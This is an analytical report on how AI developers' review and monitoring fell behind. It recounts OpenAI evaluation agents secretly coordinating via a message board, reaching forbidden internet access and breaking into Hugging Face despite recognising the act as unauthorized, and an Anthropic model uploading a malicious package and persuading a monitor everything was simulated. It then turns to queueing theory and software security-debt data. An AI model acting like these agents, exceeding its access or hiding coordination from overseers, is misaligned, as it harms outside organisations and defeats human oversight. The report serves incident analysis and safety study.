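OpenAI's problem began during training in May, when agents meant to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal software service. Some also reached the internet. The table traces the warnings from that point, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report.

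| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent use the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say |
| June 27 | On-call responders traced an alert to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using a message board | Advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the software service | Took it offline, rebuilt it and let the evaluations resume on July 7 |
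| July 17 | Staff learned that Hugging Face had reported a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity on internal accounts | Began stopping the evaluation, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, about six weeks after the first team saw something odd and two weeks after the on-call responders looked into the alert.

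According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The on-call responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. At least two groups in the company had therefore seen the most important fact, but it did not reach the people deciding whether the evaluations could safely restart. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, but the agents soon made another and were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

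A sensible person could have given the June 27 advice, though it looks terrible in hindsight. A hacking evaluation is meant to produce hacking, so an alert from one is easy to explain innocently. The responders would have had to recognize that these agents had gone beyond their task, and that agents working together could do things no single agent could. OpenAI writes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report, published the same day, it writes only that they "could have" done so.

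OpenAI's reported breakup of its Preparedness team can't explain the missed warnings, because it came after the attack.

### The monitors that were not running

Before the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to read other models' reasoning across most of its internal coding agents and many of its main training runs. It did not use these monitors on the evaluations that led to the attack, and it also left out the instructions and automatic reviews that restrict its models' behavior when customers use them. In a test after the incident, adding the instructions and software from its customer products could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

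OpenAI says that its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring of this kind of behavior during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. The monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

A page helps only if the person who gets it acts, and on June 27 the person on call did not. But a reasoning monitor would have given responders much better evidence than they had that day. While attacking Hugging Face, one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", which is harder to explain away than unusual network traffic.

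OpenAI now requires these monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For its more capable Astra-class models, it requires them whenever the model uses tools for any purpose. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

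The 30-minute rule may be the most valuable change because it requires someone to justify continuing an evaluation, whereas in June someone had to justify stopping it. An engineer who can't work out what is happening at three in the morning now has a clear instruction to stop.

But the rule will also add work. Ten serious alerts in a night could take up to five hours, and if nine of them are usually false, responders may learn to clear them quickly, as some of Anthropic's reviewers seem to have done. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its monitors raise or how many are real.

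### What outside investigators could check

Nearly everything known about who saw what at OpenAI comes from OpenAI. The outsiders it invited in published a detailed report, but their agreement with OpenAI left out most of the organizational questions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days' work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 full transcripts and let them use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, and nine of its researchers spoke with them in some depth. The three investigators took no payment.

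The agreement covered seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated the incident, what it planned to change, and what had happened in training since May. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a thorough investigation should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active.

The formal period began on June 26, early enough to include the June 27 alert, but nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. Wijk and colleagues therefore can't confirm that the on-call staff had good reasons for their advice, or explain why the first team's observations in May led to no action. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

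OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators had secured the right to say at the top of the report if OpenAI had cut something important without a description both sides could accept, and they reported no such case. This is decent protection against undisclosed cuts, though readers still don't have the missing details.

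The three investigators were also overloaded. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators could not read all of that in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that took them some time to catch. They checked what they could by hand and say they probably missed other errors.

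Anthropic gave METR broader terms in September. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and explicitly permits Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October.

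Permission for employees to talk may prove as important as the extra weeks. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. One of them says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. Clear written permission would at least make such disputes less likely.

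### Would more reviewers have helped?

Anthropic's spring backlog was a capacity problem by any reasonable definition, since the company had to stop the flow of work to catch up.

The attack on Hugging Face is much harder to blame on a shortage of reviewers. Someone investigated the alert on June 27 and worked out roughly what was happening. With twice as many people on call, OpenAI might well have got the same advice a little sooner.

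Poor communication explains more than overloaded review does. If the leaders who approved the July restart had known what their colleagues had seen in May and June, they would have had a strong reason to keep the evaluations off. Extra staff don't automatically fix this and can make it worse, because each new team is another group that might not pass a warning on. OpenAI plans to specify which kinds of behavior staff must report and which teams must respond.

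It is less clear whether anyone lacked the authority to stop the evaluation. The on-call staff only "advised", so someone else may have made the decision, but OpenAI doesn't say who. Its promise to clarify who can pause work and who can approve a restart suggests that the rules were vague. But people at OpenAI could act once they saw the danger. On July 19, responders began shutting down the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. In June, the main obstacle seems to have been that staff saw no need to stop.

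Some of the monitoring had also not been switched on. OpenAI says it had historically focused its monitoring on internal coding rather than research, but doesn't fully explain why. It had some reason to look more widely. In May, METR had published a report, with OpenAI's cooperation, on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from test environments, according to The Decoder. A shortage of computing power, rather than of people, may have been part of the reason for the gap, since OpenAI says it now uses significantly more of it on these monitors.

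A shortage of time could still explain all these failures. On this account, a team with a free afternoon writes up an odd observation for colleagues or extends a monitor to a neglected area, but a team that is three weeks behind does neither. This is plausible, and nothing OpenAI has published rules it out, but there is little published support for it either. Testing it would require knowing how many alerts each responder handled or which monitoring requests the company turned down.

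OpenAI's training tasks are better evidence of overload than its alerts. The agents that first left messages in May were stuck on tasks that needed files they could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set them impossible tasks. It says the scale of its training, unstable infrastructure and small configuration mistakes make it difficult to ensure that every task works. This closely resembles Anthropic's backlog, and in this case more vetting might have removed one of the causes.

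The July evaluation had a similar defect. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The evaluation's creators had already warned that some tasks were impossible. OpenAI could not simply discard every unsolved task, because a test of dangerous abilities needs some tasks that current models can't solve. It would have had to pay experts to separate the very hard tasks from the impossible ones, and busy reviewers skip that kind of careful work first.

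Finally, many of OpenAI's agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds and joined in anyway, though a few refused. Researchers expect that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Anthropic took longer to reach this view. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and took reckless risks to finish their tasks. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

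Anthropic admits that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The rush led to an incomplete search and a wrong diagnosis, so the investigation is itself a small example of hurried review. Publishing in nine days was still probably the right decision, since the affected organizations needed to know and Anthropic corrected its account within six weeks.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehavior this serious. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and looked partly real and partly simulated. More testers would have missed the problem if they had only run the existing tests. They might have found it with time to invent new ones, but Anthropic warns that nobody knows how to cover every situation in which a model might misbehave. One of its existing monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5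 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

A decision during training probably also contributed. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5. One included a few early training environments that taught the model to accept failure rather than get around an obstacle, while the other left them out. Staff had weak evidence that these environments made the model lazy, and little evidence that they helped. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

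Anthropic is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake. The testers had done their job in time and had detected a small difference in the right direction. But the company lacked enough research to know that it should take that difference seriously, and while still in doubt it chose the model that people preferred to use.

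## Why a review team of fixed size falls behind

Waits for a review team's answers can keep growing even when the team is competent, hard-working and large enough for an average week. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why this happens and why it tends to be sudden.

### Waiting time near full capacity

Suppose a reviewer can finish 20 reviews a week on average. If 10 items arrive each week, the average item spends 0.1 week, or half a working day, between arriving and leaving. At 18 arrivals it spends half a week, and at 19 a full week. In the simplest kind of queue the formula is:

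average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Going from 18 arrivals to 19 adds less than 6% to the work but doubles the average time. At 20 or more, there is no stable average, and the queue grows without limit.

Work arrives unevenly, and a reviewer with nothing to do on Monday can't save those hours for Thursday. If the reviewer can complete 20 reviews a week and an average of 10 items arrive, a burst of 10 extra items takes about a week to clear. If an average of 19 arrive, the reviewer has room for only one more each week, and the same burst takes about 10 weeks. If an average of 20 arrive, the reviewer falls behind, because there is no spare time to make up for idle hours.

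The formula assumes a single reviewer who takes items in order. It also assumes that items arrive at random, most reviews are short but a few are very long, both averages stay constant, and nobody withdraws an item because of the wait. If several reviewers share one queue, the waits differ somewhat but the same limit applies.

Delays also grow when reviews vary in length. If every review took the same time, the average turnaround at 19 arrivals a week would fall from a week to just over half a week, even though the reviewer would work no faster. So a company may shorten its queue by making the work more uniform, for example by requiring all training environments to meet one specification.

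AI can make tasks vary more in length. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give the example of a task that takes an hour by hand. With an AI draft, a person needs only half an hour to check it, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes hours of extra work. The average task now takes 51 minutes of human time instead of 60. But if a task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes before anyone starts on it, up from 33 without AI, because the rare long repairs delay the tasks behind them. AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours.

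Bartolucci and Vivo also work out what a diligent, unbiased reviewer does as the queue grows. Every minute spent on one item delays all the others, so the reviewer skips items that look fairly safe, and skips riskier ones as congestion gets worse. In one simulation, as risky drafts became more common, the reviewer's threshold for checking a draft rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of containing an error would then go through unread. The threshold falls again if a missed error would be very harmful, so reviewers who can recognize a potential catastrophe should keep checking for it.

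Evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), software developers said that, under pressure of time and volume, changes went through without the human review they wanted. The accompanying survey was inconclusive on whether this had become more common.

### Backlogs that settle and backlogs that don't

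A company can release a product with known flaws and fix them later, so it also has to keep track of a backlog:

next month's backlog = this month's backlog + new flaws − flaws fixed

Suppose a company finds 100 new flaws a month and fixes 10% of its backlog each month. Starting from nothing, it has about 720 open flaws after a year. The backlog settles at 1,000, where the 10% fixed each month equals the 100 found. If the inflow doubles to 200, the backlog settles at 2,000, and it gets halfway there in six or seven months.

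In both cases the average flaw stays open for ten months. A manager who watches only the average repair time would therefore see no lasting change, even though the company now has twice as many flaws for an attacker to find.

Fixing a constant share of the backlog also means making more repairs as it grows. At 2,000 open flaws, 10% is 200 repairs a month, twice as many as before. This can happen if managers assign more people when the backlog looks alarming, or if one software update removes hundreds of flaws at once.

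A team of fixed size may fix a constant number of flaws each month rather than a constant share of them. If it fixes 100 a month and 110 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a month. If 200 arrive, it grows by 100 a month. The backlog will keep growing at any monthly inflow above 100, so a company needs to know which kind of team it has. Measured fix rates for deployed software help to answer this, but a single month's figure can't, because either kind of team could fix 100 flaws out of 1,000.

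### When AI speeds up one side more than the other

Suppose 100 developers produce 100 items a week and 12 reviewers can check 120. AI then triples the developers' output but makes each reviewer only 1.5 times as fast, so 300 items arrive each week and the reviewers can check 180. The company needs at least 20 reviewers to keep up, and 24 to have the same 20% margin as before. A manager who tracks reviews per person would see a 50% improvement while 120 items a week pile up or go unchecked.

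Something like this seems to be happening in programming. Code output per Anthropic engineer tripled in the year to March 2026 and review became a bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Outside the company, 77.8% of respondents to a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said more code changes had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

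An earlier study of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), compared core contributors with everyone else after the launch of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The core contributors submitted relatively fewer changes of their own. The paper reports a 42.9% fall, but this looks like an arithmetic slip, since its own estimate implies about 30%. Core contributors also reviewed other people's work in more projects, though the increase in the number of reviews they did was small and statistically weak.

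By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, agrees that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. For a reviewer, though, the raw volume is arguably the better measure, because someone has to read all the code, including code that is longer than it needs to be.

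Anthropic responded by having AI agents review nearly every proposed change, though a human still has to approve each one. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool, and they don't measure how many serious faults still get through. When Anthropic reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site, it found that automated review would have caught roughly a third of them.

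Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the gap between automating work and checking it will keep widening. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making automation cheaper, while human time and slow feedback limit how cheap checking can become. Companies then have a reason to use unverified work, since they keep the gains and others bear part of the risk. The argument is weakest where it assumes that checking will stay tied to human time. Against using AI to do the checking, the paper argues that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. That is a good reason to test such checkers, but not to assume that they will fail.

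Hiring is a temporary solution when the work keeps growing. Naito (2026) calculates in *Flow-by-Flow* that if the work needing review grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise fixed review capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. If the work triples every year, as Anthropic's code output per engineer did, the delay is less than eight months by the same formula. Slowing the growth does more, since cutting it from 30% to 15% a year nearly doubles the time before a team of fixed size is overloaded.

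A company that hires the same number of reviewers every year still falls behind eventually, because its review capacity grows linearly while the amount of work to review grows exponentially. It can keep up only if its capacity grows exponentially at least as fast, which in practice probably means using AI reviewers that improve along with the AI producing the work.

Naito's model isn't based on measured values, and he designed it for patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much work people send them. An AI developer employs the people who fill its review queue and can tell them to send less, so if its reviewers stay overloaded for years, that is partly the company's choice.

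### How rewards and deadlines weaken checking

Companies often don't make that choice, even when managers know about the problem, partly because output is easier to measure than care. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how careful the builder is with details.

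On a fixed wage, the builder is willing to do a normal day's work and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care, so the owner can ask for both. If the owner then adds a bonus for finishing early, only hours spent on speed earn extra money, so in the model the builder moves all effort to speed. If a careless renovation is worthless, the owner does best to pay no bonus, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure.

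Capability teams can measure benchmark scores, release dates and the number of training environments built, but a disaster that didn't happen is much harder to measure. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, a policy Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend, though promoting people for a successful launch could have much the same effect as rewarding lines of code.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to separate the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks and strong rewards to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks and weaker rewards to another. This is an argument for a dedicated safety team, but separation has limits, which they partly acknowledge. A pieceworker can trade care for speed, and so can someone who builds training environments, even if someone else checks the work afterwards. Strong rewards also lead builders to produce more work for the reviewers to check.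 If the company then starts judging reviewers by how many items they clear, the reviewers also have a reason to trade care for speed.

Deadlines also cause slower damage. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, studied more than a dozen companies' attempts to improve how they worked. They describe a "capability trap", in which a team meets today's target by using time it needed for maintenance, training or better tools.

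Suppose each reviewer spends 32 hours a week reviewing and eight maintaining the team's tools. To meet a deadline, everyone stops maintaining the tools and reviews for 40 hours. Output immediately rises 25%, but the neglected tools then slow everyone down by 2% a month, and the gain is gone after about 11 months. The team now needs five days to review what it used to review in four, which leaves no time to repair the tools.

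Managers may conclude from the early months that pressure works better than it does. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager demands six more hours of output from each worker. The workers find two by cutting breaks and four by skipping improvement work. The manager sees only the total and overestimates the effect of pressure by a factor of three. When output later falls, the manager applies more pressure.

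The way out involves a period of worse results. A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, had cut maintenance until breakdowns took up most of the mechanics' time. When it began to invest in prevention, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. At the chemicals company Du Pont, plants that adopted a similar program cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants without it rose by 7%. Nobody seems to have assigned the plants at random, so the ones that joined may already have had better managers. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that the savings came from a company-wide trend.

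Anthropic froze new training environments for a month, giving up some output to repair the process. Reviewers who can't get a freeze have to fit repairs into weeks that are already full.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, extends the argument to whole organizations. He pictures everyday work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from an unbearable workload by looking for easier ways to do things. Both pressures move the work toward unsafe operation.

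People often don't notice this drift because dangerous systems have several layers of protection. When one team skips a check, the other layers still work and nothing goes wrong, so the shortcut becomes normal. But another team may be relying on that check when it takes its own shortcut. Rasmussen's example is a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made decisions that saved money or time, and none of them could see how much the others had already weakened the ship's protection.

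AI developers also rely on layers of protection. Anthropic's evaluators relied on a network setting being correct, and OpenAI ran its hacking evaluations without the monitors it used elsewhere. The published accounts don't show that cost pressure caused either gap, so they fit Rasmussen's description of hidden weaknesses better than his explanation of their causes.

Rasmussen's theory is weakened by its heavy reliance on reports written after accidents, which rarely include companies that took the same shortcuts without having an accident. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift, but the modelers built the theory's pressures into it, so the result shows only that the theory is coherent.

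Jens Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns counter the drift toward unsafe work only while they continue, and that wider safety margins tend to disappear as people adapt to them. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practice working near it. That is harder in AI than in a chemical plant, where engineers know the pressure at which a tank bursts. Nobody has a comparable number for how much unreviewed training a model can safely undergo.

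### What the arithmetic leaves out

Reviewers can improve on the simple queue, which treats all items alike, by checking the dangerous ones first. Suppose 30 of the 300 weekly items in the earlier example are dangerous. If the 12 reviewers pick their 180 at random, 12 dangerous items go unchecked in an average week. If a quick first look identifies 27 of the 30 and reviewers start with those, the same team leaves only one or two unchecked.

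This assumes that the first look takes almost no time, raises no false alarms and is right nine times out of ten. Putting the riskiest work first helps little if reviewers misjudge the risk. On June 27, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the right alert and decided that the evaluation could continue.

Real queues rarely grow forever, because people react to them. Developers hold back work, managers hire, or someone waives the review. Reviewers can also reduce the inflow. If 40 faulty training tasks come from one bad template, fixing the template is much quicker than rejecting the tasks one by one.

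Some safety research doesn't work like a queue. When a team is trying to learn whether a model is hiding its real reasons, work doesn't arrive each week and has no typical completion time. Doubling the team may not produce an answer sooner, but one good idea could make every later check faster or show that the earlier ones were worthless.

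## Security debt in scans of deployed software

This arithmetic can be compared with data from commercial software, because automated scanners record when they first find a flaw and when it disappears. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) draws on scans of 1.6 million applications, which produced 141 million findings. Veracode, which sells the scanners, concludes that flaws are appearing faster than its customers can fix them.

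### How common security debt is

In 2026, 82% of the organizations in Veracode's data had security debt (flaws open for more than a year), up from 74% in 2025. The share with critical debt, meaning old flaws that are both severe and easy to exploit, rose from 50% to 60%.

The 82% figure is less alarming than it looks. A single old flaw puts an organization in this group, according to Help Net Security's *Security debt is becoming a governance issue for CISOs*. About 49% of applications carry debt, so if debt occurred independently in each application, an organization with three applications would have an 87% chance of carrying some.

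The share of applications is a better guide. It rose from 42% to 49% in a year, after staying level the year before. But some of the rise may come from a change in the sample. Veracode's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025) covered only about half a million applications, so most of those in the 2026 edition are probably new to the data.

Veracode's customers aren't a random sample of companies either. They chose to pay for security scans, so they may be more careful than average. Veracode's *Securing the Public Sector in 2026* (2026) confirms that the findings come only from the company's own platform. Veracode also sells training and AI repair tools of the kind it recommends, which gives it a reason to describe the backlog as a crisis. But it also reports that the share of applications with any flaw fell from 80% to 78%, and the share with a severe flaw fell from 56% to 51%.

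### How long flaws stay open

Measuring repair time only on fixed flaws understates it, because the slowest cases are the flaws nobody has fixed yet. Veracode's *State of Software Security Volume 11* (2020) reports a median repair time of 86 days for fixed flaws. But about a quarter of all flaws were still open, and half of those had been open for at least 216 days. Counting both groups, the half-life, or the time teams take to fix half of the flaws they discover, was about 180 days.

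Medical researchers use this method, called survival analysis, when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose a scanner finds 100 flaws on various dates, and the team fixes 20 within a month of their discovery, leaving 80% open. Another 20 are only a month old when the study ends, so nobody knows how long they will last, and they drop out of the calculation after the first month. Of the remaining 60, the team fixes 15 in their second month, leaving 75% of that group open. The estimate for two months is 80% × 75%, or 60% still open. The half-life is the age at which this running product falls to 50%.

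In the 2026 edition, Veracode puts the half-life at 243 days, slightly better than 252 days a year earlier. The table compares Veracode's survival figures with those expected from the same half-life if teams fixed flaws at a constant rate.

| Time since discovery | Flaws still open | Still open at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 42% | 35% |
| Two years | 28% | 12% |
| Five years | 10% | Under 1% |

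These figures imply that teams fix about 7% of open flaws a month in the first year and only about 3% a month after that. Old flaws are often in code that people are afraid to change, such as shared libraries or systems that bring in revenue. Teams can also easily argue that a flaw that has done no harm in two years can wait a little longer.

It is unclear what share of its backlog a typical organization fixes each month. Veracode puts the median organization at around 10%, and *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), a summary by its data-analysis partner, Cyentia Institute, repeats the figure. But the labels on Veracode's chart appear to divide applications into ten equal groups, and the middle label is 4.4%. In the 2025 edition, organizations that fixed more than 10% a month were in the top quarter. The lower figure therefore looks more plausible for a typical application. At 4.4% a month,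 the backlog in the earlier example of 100 new flaws a month would settle at about 2,300 instead of 1,000.

The labels on the 2025 chart are almost identical. This would be expected if teams fix a constant share of their backlog, or if they fix a constant number of items and their backlogs have stayed about the same size. It is unclear from Veracode's figures which kind of team is more common.

Flaws in third-party code, mostly open-source libraries, have a half-life of 358 days. In 2025, Veracode reported separate half-lives of about 12 months for third-party code and eight months for code that companies had written themselves. If an application uses a library that relies on a second library, updating the second to fix a flaw can break the first. Third-party code accounts for 9% of all security debt but 66% of critical debt.

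Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) provides a partial check using data from a different company's customers. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security tools, examined third-party libraries in tens of thousands of applications. It found that 87% of organizations were running at least one service with a known exploitable flaw, and that 40% of all services had such a flaw. The median library was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 a year earlier.

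Datadog also found that, among applications with at least one vulnerable library, the average number of high or critical flaws fell from 13.5 to 8. Veracode found that, over a similar period, flaws rated both severe and easy to exploit rose from 8.3% to 11.3% of all findings. These results are compatible because the share of dangerous flaws can rise while their number falls, and the two companies use different definitions. Datadog's figure is a reason not to assume that every measure of software security is getting worse.

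Neither company linked the open flaws to break-ins. A flaw may sit in a program that no attacker can reach, or attackers may never exploit it. The backlog measures how much repair work companies have put off and is only a rough guide to the harm they will suffer.

### Why better detection makes the backlog longer

Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws. A scanner finds 200 and the team fixes 100, leaving a backlog of 100. If a better scanner finds 400 and the team still fixes 100, the backlog is 300. The program is equally safe in both cases, because 900 flaws remain, but the larger backlog makes the team look worse.

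A growing backlog can therefore mean that a company has started looking properly. Veracode tells its customers that those who use more kinds of scans will find more flaws. But finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone fixes it, and attackers can use similar tools to look for it.

AI is adding to the number of security flaws found. GitHub's *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) describes an open-source AI agent that searched for them. Veracode suspects that AI-written code is also creating more dangerous flaws, but its scans can't distinguish AI-written code from human code, so they can't show how much AI has contributed.

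### How teams choose what to fix

A team that can't fix every flaw can rank them by severity (how much damage an attack could do) and exploitability (how easy or likely an attack is). About 11% of Veracode's findings score high on both. A team that fixes even 5% of its flaws a month could fix those in a few months, if it worked on nothing else and no new ones appeared.

Most teams don't fix severe flaws much faster than lesser ones. According to Veracode, the half-life of severe flaws in 2025 was only about a month shorter. Veracode didn't measure why, but severe flaws may be harder to fix.

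Datadog shortens the list further by lowering a flaw's severity rating if the service is not in production or not exposed to the internet, if no public exploit exists, or if a standard forecast puts the chance of attackers using the flaw below 1%. Only 18% of "critical" flaws keep that rating. This greatly reduces a busy team's work, but the ratings depend on facts that can change. Someone may connect an internal service to the internet, and AI may make exploits easier to write than past attacks would suggest.

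Repair capacity also depends partly on how managers divide hours between fixing flaws and building new features. Chris Wysopal, Veracode's chief security evangelist, told Help Net Security that companies should formally record which risks they accept and require teams to fix high-risk flaws before release. A rule limited to high-risk flaws blocks far fewer releases than one that covers every flaw, so managers are less likely to waive it.

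### Whether frequent scanning speeds up repair

Teams that scan more often fix flaws sooner. In Veracode's 2020 data, teams took 217 days to fix half the flaws in applications scanned no more than 12 times a year, and 62 days in those scanned at least daily. An earlier edition, Cyentia Institute's *State of Software Security, Vol. 9*, credited frequent scanning and a DevSecOps approach with cutting fix times more than 11-fold.

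These comparisons don't show that scanning caused the difference. A company that scans daily probably has largely automated development and managers who care about security, so it might fix flaws quickly even with fewer scans. When Veracode's analysts controlled for factors including the application's size and number of flaws, an increase of one standard deviation in scan frequency was associated with a half-life only 22.5 days shorter. The model can't adjust for unrecorded factors, such as the team's skill.

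Veracode's method of measuring repair time also favors teams that scan often. Veracode counts a flaw as fixed only when a later scan confirms the fix. If a team scans every six months and fixes a flaw within a week, its recorded repair time is still six months. Some of the gap between 217 and 62 days must come from this delay.

The trend over time doesn't offer much support either. Veracode's *DevSecOps Is Mainstream* (2022) reports that scans per application rose about 20-fold between 2010 and 2021, and Dark Reading's *Vulnerability Scanning Triples, Leading to Two-Thirds Fewer Flaws* relays the company's view that this and other DevSecOps practices had cut repair times by a third. Yet the half-life was about 180 days in the 2020 edition and 252 in the 2025 one. The editions cover different applications, so the increase doesn't prove that scanning failed, but it is hard to reconcile with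 a large and lasting benefit.

The state of the software seems to affect how quickly flaws get fixed more than the team's habits do. In Veracode's 2020 model, a team with poor practices would fix half the flaws in a small, new, fairly clean application in 25 days, while a team with good practices would need 184 days for a large, old application full of flaws. A team with poor practices would take 314 days on that old application, so good practices still save more than four months.

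Datadog found a similar pattern with release frequency. Libraries were a median of 172 days behind in services that teams deployed daily and 295 days behind in those deployed less than once a month. Updating too quickly is also risky, because attackers sometimes publish malicious versions of popular libraries. Half of organizations had used a new library version within a day of its release. Datadog suggests waiting about a week, which would give others time to spot most malicious versions.

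### How Android prevented a whole class of flaw

Google's Android operating system is the best counterexample to the trend of growing backlogs. Much of its older code is in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not access. Attackers can often use such mistakes to take control of a device. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Kotlin, automatically prevent most of these mistakes.

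Around 2019, the Android team began moving new code to memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% in 2025.

The memory-safety share can fall simply because other flaws become more common, so the absolute numbers matter too. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, reports Google's counts of 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Google projected 36 for 2024, which would be an 84% fall in five years. If the shares and counts cover the same flaws, all other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114.

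It may seem odd that changing only the new code could help so much. The reason is that most flaws are in code that someone wrote or changed recently, and people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. In Google's simulation, the average flaw lasts 2.5 years, and the share that remains after *t* years is:

remaining share = e^(−t/2.5)

About 14% of memory-safety flaws are left after five years. If programmers stop adding new ones, the old ones keep disappearing at this rate without anyone having to rewrite the old code.

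Reviewers spend time on every change, so their work doubles when the amount of code doubles. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, applies the same rule to every line and rejects violations before a reviewer sees them. Google had also tried looking for memory-safety flaws with automated tests, but teams needed constant pressure to run the tests and fix what they found, and flaws still turned up in extensively tested code.

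The switch to Rust also reduced the load on reviewers. According to Vander Stoep, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and programmers had to withdraw the medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Many of the same programmers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But nobody assigned the work at random, and the parts of Android that people choose to write in Rust may be easier.

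Vander Stoep's claim that Rust reduces the density of memory-safety flaws more than 1,000-fold is less well supported. It compares a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines of Rust with a historical rate of about 1,000 flaws per million lines of C and C++. People have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. Still, if 50 more turned up in the Rust code, its flaw density would be only about a hundredth of the C and C++ rate.

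Prevention also depends on the tool that enforces it. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't fully check. Rust's standard library also relies on such sections. In November 2026, a Microsoft laboratory used AI to find memory-safety flaws in the library. Programs written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them (Bae, *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*). A flaw in the library can affect many programs at once, but reviewers at least know which small part of the code to examine.

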